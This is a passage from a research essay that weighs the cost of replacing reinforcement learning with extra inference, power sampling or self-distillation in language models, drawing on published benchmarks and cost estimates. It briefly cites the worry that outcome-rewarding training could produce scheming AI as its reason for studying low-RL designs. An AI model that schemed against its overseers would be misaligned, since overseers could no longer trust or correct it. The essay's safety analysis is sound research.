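The effect on combined cost also depends on how the developer initially splits its spending between RL and inference. If it spends 20 times as much on inference as on RL, cutting RL spending to a tenth triples the combined cost. If it has overspent on RL, with twice as much going to RL as to inference, the same cut raises the combined cost by only about 12 per cent.

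These totals leave out pretraining, which both designs need and which can also make up for lost RL. Ord cites earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute, and infers that getting the same gain from RL alone would take a millionfold increase. Ord calls this an educated guess. If it is right, the cheapest plan puts half of all spending into pretraining, a third into inference and a sixth into RL. The table gives each design's total cost as a multiple of the cost of the cheapest design that performs equally well.

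| RL spending | RL and inference only | With pretraining, held fixed | With pretraining free to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| A tenth | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| A hundredth | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

In the bottom-right case, the developer makes up for a hundredfold cut in RL by spending about 2.5 times as much on both pretraining and inference. That would roughly double its total costs, whereas relying on inference alone would nearly quadruple them.

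A developer may not be able to buy that much more pretraining. Ord describes pretraining as stalled, and useful text is scarce. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on pretraining let the company match the capabilities of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has also fixed its pretraining problems.

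For comparison with these multiples, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

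If prices keep falling at that speed, a cost 2.1 times as high puts a developer four to six months behind, and a cost 6.7 times as high puts it ten to fourteen months behind. A low-RL developer may not get all of the savings, because some come from training models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate how good the cheaper models are. Rivals' prices fall too, so waiting does not close the gap between them and the low-RL developer.

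### RL makes long reasoning useful

RL and inference are partly complements, because RL also teaches models to make good use of long reasoning, so cutting RL makes extra inference less valuable. Under the formula they are substitutes, and a developer can always make up for less of one with more of the other.

Ord's own evidence for this is an earlier comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Sonnet model from which Anthropic probably trained it. On a set of hard competition problems, Ord drew a line through the newer model's accuracy at different reasoning lengths and measured how far the older model fell below that line. At the older model's reasoning length, RL added 6 percentage points. The newer model could also reason for about 30 times as long, which added 28 points. On GPQA Diamond the two contributions were 9 and 15 points, and on a mock AIME they were 4 and 45.

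In practice, RL did not reduce the inference bill, which complicates the economic objection. Ord estimates that RL added about 1 per cent to the cost of training, while most of the headline results required 30 times as much inference.

However, Ord credits RL with making the longer reasoning productive. The older model could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much. A developer who cuts RL deeply might therefore gain nothing from paying for longer reasoning.

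Suppose, as an invented example, that a hundredfold cut in RL lowers accuracy by 30 points and also halves the gain from each tenfold increase in inference, from 30 points to 15. Recovering the lost points then takes 100 times the inference instead of 10 times, and the combined cost of RL and inference rises to 67 times the minimum instead of 6.7 times. If the model's accuracy stops improving after its reasoning has tripled in length, it never recovers those points.

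In the discussion of Ord's essay, a commenter guessed that Grok 4 had received at least 10,000 times as much RL as a purely pretrained version, and asked whether the pretrained version could match it with 100 times the inference. Ord did not say that it could, but replied that most of RL's benefit comes from enabling longer reasoning, so RL does not avoid rising inference costs. Epoch AI thinks RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not have completed with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluator METR uses.

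Other developers' training runs show the same link between RL and answer length. The report *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a Chinese reasoning model whose accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68 to 80 per cent during RL while its average answer grew to more than 20,000 tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) describes a 36-billion-parameter model trained on competitive programming. As training progressed, its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its average answer length.

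These correlations can't show how much of the gain came from length alone, because the weights were changing at the same time. Zhang and colleagues also report a comparison that comes closer to separating the effects of length and training. They gave one model a preliminary round of RL in which it judged whether other solutions were correct. At an average of about 70,000 tokens, it later solved about 38 per cent of the problems, compared with 33 per cent for a model without that round. So RL can improve results at a given length as well as make longer answers useful.

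Longer answers also increase the compute RL needs, which may help explain the shallow slope of OpenAI's RL chart. If answers grow in proportion to the number of training steps, then by the time a developer has run ten times as many steps, each step uses ten times as much compute and total compute has risen a hundredfold. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, it will rise only half as fast with compute as it would if answers stayed the same length. Ord and a commenter discussed this explanation but didn't settle on it.

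Zhang and colleagues found that, at about 100,000 tokens per answer, a single training step took about four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. They turned to inference instead, running 16 parallel attempts at each problem with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision. This used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, roughly a hundred times the length of a single long answer. The system's final answer was correct as often as the underlying model got at least one of 16 ordinary attempts right. But they had used RL to train the model for this procedure, so the result doesn't show that a model with little RL training could use that much inference equally well.

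Developers can also use RL to shorten reasoning. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model at first improved by thinking for longer, then began solving problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to improve further. In the middle phase, RL reduced the inference needed for each query, as the economic objection assumes. A developer that used little RL would have to find another way to get that reduction.

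Ord's cost figures suggest a partial way round the problem that RL and inference compute are complements. If the first reasoning models learned to use long reasoning from RL that cost about 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a developer could keep a small amount of RL and avoid most of the later increases. It is unclear how much safer this would be, because the worry about scheming concerns how strongly training rewards results, and even 1 per cent of a large training budget can pay for many rewarded attempts.

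### Later measurements

In its reply, Epoch AI calls the data behind the exchange rate thin, because the estimate rests on a handful of points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Ord's paper partly makes up for the missing numbers by reproducing another version of the charts with relative compute marked on both. That is enough to compare the slopes, but not to work out how much compute OpenAI used.

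The choice of benchmarks is harder to defend. The RL curves come from AIME, whose answers a program can check immediately, and the only evaluations outside mathematics compare finished models.

Epoch AI also thinks RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It cites the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Their recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a widely used RL method from DeepSeek.

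If OpenAI's slope doubled too and the returns to inference stayed the same, ten times more RL would improve performance as much as ten times more inference. Halving RL from the new optimum would then raise the combined cost by 25 per cent. Cutting it to a tenth would multiply the cost by about 5, and cutting it to a hundredth by about 50.

That is a much larger penalty than Ord's rate implies, but the evidence for it is indirect. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its early recipe compared with GRPO. On the other hand, Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out other ways of using inference, such as choosing among many samples, so the returns to inference may be better than he estimated.

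Khatri and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea of a single rate. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. They fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the fitted curve closely predicted the second half.

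In one set of runs, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, which means that going from a tenth to nine-tenths of the eventual gain takes about nine times as much compute. Another tenfold increase can then add at most the last tenth. The same increase in RL compute can therefore replace a lot of inference or hardly any, depending on how far training has already gone. OpenAI's curve may have stayed straight for so long partly because it combines results from two models, whereas each of these curves describes one model training on one set of problems.

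Allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, which is more evidence that RL and inference are complements. Pretraining matters as well. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied that last effect by pretraining small models on human chess games and then using RL on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, and rose faster for models that had seen more games in pretraining. For the smallest model they compared, with 20 million parameters, the best share of training compute for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total training compute grew. They found a similar link between pretraining and the returns to RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model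 trained on mathematics.

If this holds for much larger models, the penalty for avoiding RL grows with the scale of pretraining, rather than staying constant as it does in a formula with fixed exponents. Extra pretraining would also do less to help a low-RL developer keep up, since rivals who pretrain just as heavily would get more from their RL.

The returns to RL also depend on the subject. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Error rates on new mathematics problems fell predictably as compute increased, and larger models learned more efficiently, though the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. Coding and science scores barely moved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. RL on mathematics may therefore save little inference for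 a customer who wants code. A developer would have to pay for RL in each area, which raises the one-off cost F. A low-RL rival would lose least in areas where nobody has done RL.

As of October 2026, researchers were still debating the shape of the scaling curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding problems flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the original compute, but those for coding and planning were less so.

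None of these experiments produces a better exchange rate. Finding one would require varying RL and inference separately and recording which combinations gave equal results. Ord's rate is still a useful rough guide to what moderate changes in RL would have cost OpenAI on mathematics and science questions in 2024 and 2025. Its exponent could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which matters far more for deep cuts than for shallow ones. Halving RL raises costs by 11 per cent on Ord's rate and 25 per cent on the steeper one, while a hundredfold cut multiplies them by 6.7 and 50 respectively.

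The evidence is weakest at low levels of RL compute, where a low-RL design would operate. Khatri and colleagues generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run out of their fits because the early results made the curves unstable. OpenAI's charts start with models that had already had some RL. Researchers have to test base models directly to find out what a model can do without capability-raising RL.

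## Experiments that replace reinforcement learning with extra sampling

The most direct test is to give a base model more computation per question and compare its scores with those of a copy trained with RL. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this using power sampling, a method that needs neither training nor a way to check answers. On a standard set of maths problems, two base models came within four percentage points of their RL-trained copies. Karan and Du estimate that the base models generated about nine times as many tokens to do this.

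### How power sampling works

A base model gives each possible answer a probability p, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Ordinary sampling produces each answer with probability p. Power sampling aims to produce each answer with probability proportional to p^α, and Karan and Du set α to 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 2⁴, or 16, times as likely. The method relies on the assumption that more probable answers are correct more often.

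Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour likely tokens more strongly, looks like the same thing and costs nothing extra. But it applies the exponent to one token at a time. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give an example that shows the difference. An imaginary model has to work out 2 + 2. It starts by guessing 60 per cent of the time and by planning 40 per cent of the time. Guessing leads to the right answer in 55 per cent of cases, and planning in 95 per cent. With α at 4, the probabilities are:

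| Whole answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Chance of being right | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

At low temperature, the model guesses 84 per cent of the time because guessing is the more likely first step. Power sampling compares the probabilities of whole answers, and the most likely one starts with a plan. If planning usually led to the wrong answer, 5, power sampling would also produce that answer more often.

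Nobody can add up p^α over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two candidates. It works like this:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random point anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
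3. The program computes the ratio [p(new)^α ÷ p(old)^α] × [q(old) ÷ q(new)], where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. If the ratio is 1 or more, the new version replaces the old one. If it is 0.3, the new version replaces the old one 30 per cent of the time.
4. After ten rewrites the model adds another block, and the process repeats. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier blocks.

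### Scores against GRPO

Karan and Du tested three small open models. Two have 7 billion parameters, and the third, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, isn't strictly a base model because it had already been trained to follow instructions. They compared each model with a copy trained by GRPO, which generates a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training problems were all mathematics. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks. All scores are the percentage of problems solved, with one final answer per problem.

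| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
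| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87 per cent of the gain that GRPO gave the two Qwen models. But sampling at a low temperature, which needs no extra computation, recovered 67 per cent of the gain for one model and 54 per cent for the other. Power sampling's extra computation raised accuracy by a further six to eight percentage points.

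The Phi comparison is weak evidence about RL in general, because GRPO barely improved that model's maths and made its coding worse. The coding scores are also hard to trust. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0 per cent on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, which is nearly double Karan and Du's figure for the same model and higher than the GRPO copy's 56.1. Differences in prompting or grading probably explain much of the gap, and they could just as easily explain power sampling's lead over GRPO on code. The GRPO copy was also trained only on maths problems, which makes it a poor baseline for a coding test.

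### The number of tokens

By the time the model has written k blocks, the text is 192k tokens long, and a rewrite from a random point regenerates half of it on average. With ten rewrites per block, the total grows with the square of the answer's length. Karan and Du estimate the multiple of ordinary generation as

(rewrites per block × answer length) / (4 × block length) = (10 × 679) / (4 × 192) = 8.84

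Azizi and colleagues give a fuller formula, 1 + M(K + 1)/4, where M is the number of rewrites per block and K is the number of blocks. It counts the first draft, which Karan and Du leave out, and comes to about 12 with their settings.

These figures are close to m, the multiple of inference that a system without RL needs, because the GRPO model's answers were almost the same length, at 671 tokens. They aren't exactly m because the scores differ. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten rewrites per block, so a developer couldn't close the remaining gap on MATH500 by adding more rewrites.

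The multiple also rises with answer length. With 192-token blocks, the fuller formula gives 44 for a 3,072-token answer, the longest Karan and Du allowed. For a 20,000-token answer, about the average that MiniMax-M1 reached during its RL training, it gives more than 260. A developer could hold the multiple at 44 by dividing every answer into sixteen blocks, but each block of a 20,000-token answer would then be over a thousand tokens long, and Karan and Du expect longer blocks to need more rewrites.

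### Faster versions

Most later work has tried to make power sampling faster. Ji and colleagues replaced rewriting with looking ahead. Their program takes the eight most likely next steps, generates eight trial continuations of each, and favours the steps that lead to more likely text. It scored 75.8 and 70.8 per cent on MATH500 with the two Qwen models, slightly higher than the original method, and ran up to ten times faster.

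Azizi and colleagues instead had the model write 64 candidates in parallel. The program checks them every 64 tokens and, when a few dominate, drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. This cut the waiting time from 10–43 times that of an ordinary answer to 0.8–3.3 times. But the model still generates 64 tokens for every token in the final answer. The other 63 candidates add little delay because a chip writing one answer has a lot of spare capacity. A busy provider already fills that capacity with other customers' queries, so its costs would rise much more than the waiting time does.

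Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, built on the observation that a model's uncertainty is high at only a few places in an answer. Their program skips any block where uncertainty is low throughout, starts rewrites near the points where it is high, and tries five rewrites at a time. One version rewrites only within the current block, and the other can go back to the beginning. They ran each method eight times, which most of these experiments did not do. The original power sampling averaged 72.1 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, below the 74.8 that Karan and Du reported. At the recommended settings, the new method averaged 73.0 to 74.6. Its gains on HumanEval and GPQA were too small to distinguish from chance.

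The speed-up over the original reached 12.6 times, but token counts rose. At the recommended settings, the quicker version generated about 25 to 27 tokens for each token of the answer, and the more accurate one generated 77 to 89. A more aggressive setting reduced the quicker version's figure to 9.4 but lowered its accuracy to 69.8 per cent, about the same as with low temperature alone in Karan and Du's test.

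Ji and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, taking the most common of 16 separately sampled answers. This beat every form of power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tokens generated per token of answer | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 1 | 69.0 |
| Karan and Du | 9 to 12 (calculated) | 74.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, current block only | 25 to 27 | 73.0 to 73.8 |
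| Guo and colleagues, whole text | 77 to 89 | 74.4 to 74.6 |
| Azizi and colleagues | 64 | 76.1 |
| Most common of 16 answers | 16 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 78.5 |

So sampling matched RL for this model on this test, and m is about 16 or a little less, since Ji and colleagues don't report smaller votes. The same vote with Qwen2.5-7B reached only 67.0 per cent, against 74.0 for GRPO.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these programs sample from p^α at all. When they ran the 64-candidate method, only about eight candidates still had significant weight after 64 tokens, and all the finished answers came from six distinct openings. A cruder program that repeatedly copied the most likely partial answers produced most of the same gains. They then trained a model to match p^α much more closely, and its accuracy improved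 only for some models and tasks. A search that uses less compute might therefore do as well as the elaborate ones, but there is little reason to expect that a closer approximation to p^α would match RL.

### A stronger RL-trained opponent

The results look worse for sampling when the RL is better. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to newer base models and compared the results with those of copies trained by GRPO on a larger set of maths problems. They sampled from the base models at a moderately low temperature, so the baseline scores already included the gains from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute.

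| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18 to 27 per cent of RL's gain. Karan and Du's result would be 61 to 70 per cent if it were also measured from low-temperature sampling, so the stronger baseline explains only part of the drop. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Long answers seemed to be partly responsible, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent under power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

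RL training doubled the number of tokens the 4-billion-parameter model wrote per AIME problem, to about 6,500. A low-RL system could therefore make two attempts with the inference compute of one RL answer.

The researchers also tested a much cheaper method in the same experiments. They forced the base model to start its answers with "Alright", as the RL-trained model did, and then let it continue without further intervention. Its AIME score rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the way to the RL-trained model's 19.3 per cent. Adding one word costs a developer almost nothing, unless it makes the rest of the answer longer. But the researchers knew which word to use because they had seen the RL-trained model's answers.

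It is unsettled whether RL creates new ability or draws out what the base model already has. Base models can solve more problems than their GRPO-trained copies when given enough attempts. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a newer RL method solved three AIME problems on which both the base model and its GRPO-trained copy failed 4,096 times.

### Finding the right answer and recognising it

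Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained copy the same number of attempts at each MATH500 problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They repeated this with 24 ways of sampling, such as different temperatures. With one, two or four attempts, the RL-trained model solved more problems under all 24. With eight attempts, the base model matched or beat it under two of them, and with sixteen attempts, under 13.

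A customer usually wants one answer, so a more useful number is how many base attempts match a single RL attempt. Sun and colleagues fitted a rule for this:

base attempts ≈ a × (RL attempts)^0.6

On MATH500, a ranged from 2.3 to 7.0 across seven models and was 2.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. So two or three attempts by that base model produce at least one correct answer about as often as one attempt by the RL-trained model. Because the exponent is below 1, the gap narrows as both models get more attempts, and under the rule they are equal at about 11 attempts each. The rule's predictions are typically off by three to five percentage points.

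RL is this easy to replace only if someone can tell which attempt is right. That may be nearly true for code with a complete set of tests, or for a proof that a computer can check. For most questions, a developer has to pick an answer some other way, and the usual ways are much less efficient. Choosing the most likely of 32 answers got Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 68.4 per cent on MATH500, slightly worse than one answer at low temperature. In Azizi and colleagues' test of the same model, 16 power-sampled answers included a correct one for about 98 per cent of problems, while a single answer was right for about 76 per cent, and a developer without a checker would miss out on that 22-point gain.

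Voting works only if the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins almost any large vote. But if the other 60 per cent of attempts all give the same wrong answer, extra sampling makes the system less accurate. A vote among five attempts is then right 32 per cent of the time, and a vote among 25 is right only 15 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues tested voting on MATH500 with six models. For four of them, voting among up to 16 answers from the base model did not come within five points of the best score that voting achieved with the RL-trained copy.

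An imperfect checker can also raise costs. The base model described earlier finds the last three digits of 7⁹⁹⁹ in 5 of 100 attempts. If its checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones, the first answer to pass is right only about half the time. For that answer to be right 99 per cent of the time, the checker could accept no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Repeated checking or a stronger checking model might achieve this, but the developer would pay for the extra checking on every query as well.

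A system that picks the best of many attempts needs a way to check answers for as long as it is in use. RL needs one only during training, when the developer can choose problems whose answers it already knows. Afterwards, the model can answer questions that nobody has a way to check. This may be RL's largest practical advantage over sampling, and comparisons that only count attempts omit it.

### The price of a query and the price of the training

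Sun and colleagues' records allow a rough estimate of what these multiples cost. Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B produced about 27 million tokens per hour on an Nvidia H100 chip. Assuming the chip rents for $2.70 an hour, a million tokens cost about 10 cents.

A 671-token answer from the GRPO model then costs about 0.007 cents. Power sampling uses 8.84 times as many tokens, so an answer costs about 0.06 cents. A million questions would cost about $67 with the GRPO model and $600 with power sampling.

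The RL run was also cheap. The training set had 7,500 problems, and Karan and Du give 16 attempts per problem as typical. At 671 tokens per attempt, one pass through the set takes about 80 million tokens, or $8. If updating the weights costs three times as much as generating the attempts, and the developer makes ten passes, the run costs about $320 and pays for itself after roughly 600,000 questions. ChatGPT received that many messages every 21 seconds in mid-2025. The price of the chip doesn't affect the break-even point, because it changes the costs of training and extra sampling in the same proportion.

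Karan and Du point out that answering a set of questions by power sampling generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO over a set of the same size, with eight attempts per question. But the GRPO model can then answer the next set with the ordinary amount of compute.

The $320 leaves out salaries, failed runs and the work of collecting problems. If these made the RL a thousand times more expensive, it would break even after 600 million questions, or about six hours of ChatGPT's traffic. With a free and perfect checker, the base model would need only 2.6 attempts per question, and the original $320 run would break even after about 3.5 million questions instead of 600,000.

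Token counts may also make power sampling look more efficient than it is. When Sun and colleagues ran rewriting searches of this kind on MATH500, each run took about 42 hours of chip time on average, compared with 0.19 hours for an ordinary sampling method. That is over 200 times as much, and at that rate a question would cost more than a cent. Research code often leaves chips idle, so a commercial version would surely do better, but rewrites that must wait for one another are hard to run efficiently.

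### Small models, short answers and no agents

All of the direct comparisons with RL used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Ji and colleagues also tested their method on a 32-billion-parameter model, but they had no RL-trained copy of it for comparison. Their method raised the model's MATH500 score from 57.7 to 74.8 per cent, while low-temperature sampling alone raised it to 68.2 per cent.

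Whether sampling can replace RL depends more on the kind of RL than on the size of the model. In Karan and Du's test, GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers only from 600 to 671 tokens. Ord compared the Claude models and attributed most of the gain from RL to reasoning that was about 30 times longer. These experiments therefore test whether sampling can replace RL that makes a model's short answers more reliable. It often can, but it uses roughly ten to twenty times the tokens. The RL in leading companies' products is mostly the kind that improves answers through longer reasoning, and the AIME results suggest that power sampling is a poor replacement for it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still allowed only 8,192 tokens per answer, far fewer than commercial reasoning models use.

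There appears to be no published test of this substitution on long agent tasks, such as a day's work on a software project. Ji and colleagues list agents as future work. Several of the problems above would get worse on such tasks. By the fuller formula, a 100,000-token task with 192-token blocks would need about 1,300 times the tokens of a single attempt. Rewriting an early step means undoing everything the agent did afterwards, which is possible in a copy of a code repository but not after the agent has sent an email. Running many attempts in parallel avoids this, but each attempt needs its own copy of the working environment, and someone still has to judge which project is best.

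Long tasks are also where the safety case for avoiding RL is strongest, because Carlsmith and Brandes both worry most about training that rewards the outcome of extended, open-ended work. Nobody has measured m for these tasks, where a low-RL developer would most need to know it.

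## Training a model on the results of its own expensive inference

A developer that spends a lot of inference on each question gets better answers than its model usually gives. It can then fine-tune the model on those answers, training it further so that it gives similar ones at the first attempt. Training a model to produce directly what a more expensive process produced is called distillation. The developer pays for this training once instead of paying for the extra inference on every question, so a developer that starts with a low-RL design has an obvious reason to do it.

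A commenter on Ord's scaling essay argued that the cost of extra inference need not be permanent, because a developer can filter or verify the outputs and train a model on the ones that pass. Gains that come mostly from inference today could then become training gains, though only measurement can show how long the extra cost lasts.

Distillation may pay for itself much sooner than RL, because customers have already paid for the sampling. Suppose a base model needs nine attempts per query at one cent each, and the developer fine-tunes it on a million answers it has already sold. Fine-tuning takes about three times the compute of inference, so it costs roughly three cents an answer, or $30,000 in total. If one attempt is then as good as nine, the developer saves eight cents a query and breaks even after 375,000 queries, which ChatGPT received about every 13 seconds in mid-2025. The saving is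 largest for designs that use the most inference, so the developers that avoid RL most strictly have the most to gain from distilling.

### Board games

The method predates today's language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search, which examines many possible continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The network learns to imitate the search, and the search then uses the improved network to decide which continuations to examine, so it chooses better moves in the next round.

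*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the same loop in AlphaZero. The network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both to look ahead. If the network gives a 10 per cent probability of choosing a move but the search chooses it 60 per cent of the time, training raises the network's probability towards 60 per cent. The program plays against itself, trains on the games, and repeats.

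Search remained valuable after this distillation. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, at 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it. A language-model developer might likewise keep paying for inference after distilling, using the savings to attempt harder tasks.

AlphaZero is also Brandes's example of training that has no reason to stop at human level. A developer that chose search over RL, and then repeatedly trained its model on what the search found, would be using AlphaZero's method. Its model would at least start from human text, which AlphaZero did not.

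### Language models

*STaR* (2022) applied a simpler version to language models:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a set whose answers the developer knows.
2. A program throws away the attempts that end in a wrong answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest.
4. The improved model tries the problems again, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising.

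In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that could already follow instructions, on its own correct solutions for four rounds. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to every training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 correct ones, with at most one per problem. Accuracy with a single answer rose from 41.9 per cent to 52.5, 56.0, 56.9 and finally 57.6. The researchers replaced the whole training set each round, so a growing amount of data can't explain the improvement.

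Before training, the model got at least one of 20 attempts right on 76.0 per cent of problems. Four rounds of distillation therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy that 20 attempts and a perfect checker would have added. The 9-billion-parameter version recovered almost three-quarters. Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, 2,000 of which raised the smaller model only to 45.5 per cent.

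Distillation can also work without a checker. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) used power sampling to answer 500 maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then fine-tuned the model on those answers without removing the wrong ones. The trained model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH500 with one low-temperature answer per problem. Power sampling from the original model scored 71.4 per cent and generated roughly nine to twelve times as many tokens.

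Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, saved more by building the sampler into the training, without using the correct answers at any step. The model writes 16 candidate answers to each training question, a frozen copy of the original model scores them by the probability it assigns them, and training favours those with high scores.

| Model and test | One answer before | Extra inference before | One answer after |
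|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K, filtered by correctness | 41.9 | 76.0 (any of 20) | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K, filtered by correctness | 66.4 | 88.4 (any of 20) | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500, 500 stored answers | 68.3 | 71.4 (power sampling) | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500, sampler inside training | 66.8 | 79.2 (16 candidates) | 78.4 |

In the last row, one answer from the trained model keeps 94 per cent of the gain from 16 candidates. The training run was tiny, at 300 steps with two questions and a total of 32 answers per step, or 9,600 answers overall. If updating the weights takes three times as much compute as generating the answers, the run used as much compute as generating about 38,000 answers. Generating one answer instead of 16 saves 15 per query, so the savings match the training compute after roughly 2,600 queries of similar length.

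Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually easy to improve. Potraghloo and colleagues note that it gets better even when the training signal is unrelated to correctness. They found a gain of nearly 13 points on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B-Base, but only about 3 points with a Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Running the 16-candidate sampler again on the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B added just 1.6 points, so a second round of the same training would have taught the model little.

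Agent developers have started to use filtered fine-tuning on longer tasks. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer and learn from runs that a program has verified. Training takes several rounds, each starting from the same base model to avoid drift. After this distillation stage, the developers added RL with rewards for successful results to "break through the capability plateau".

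### Why filtering is so close to RL

For a reward of 1 or 0, fine-tuning on correct answers starts out in exactly the same direction as RL. Let π(y) be the model's probability of giving answer y to some question, let r(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's chance of being right. The average reward is p. RL changes the weights along the gradient of p, which is the direction that raises it fastest:

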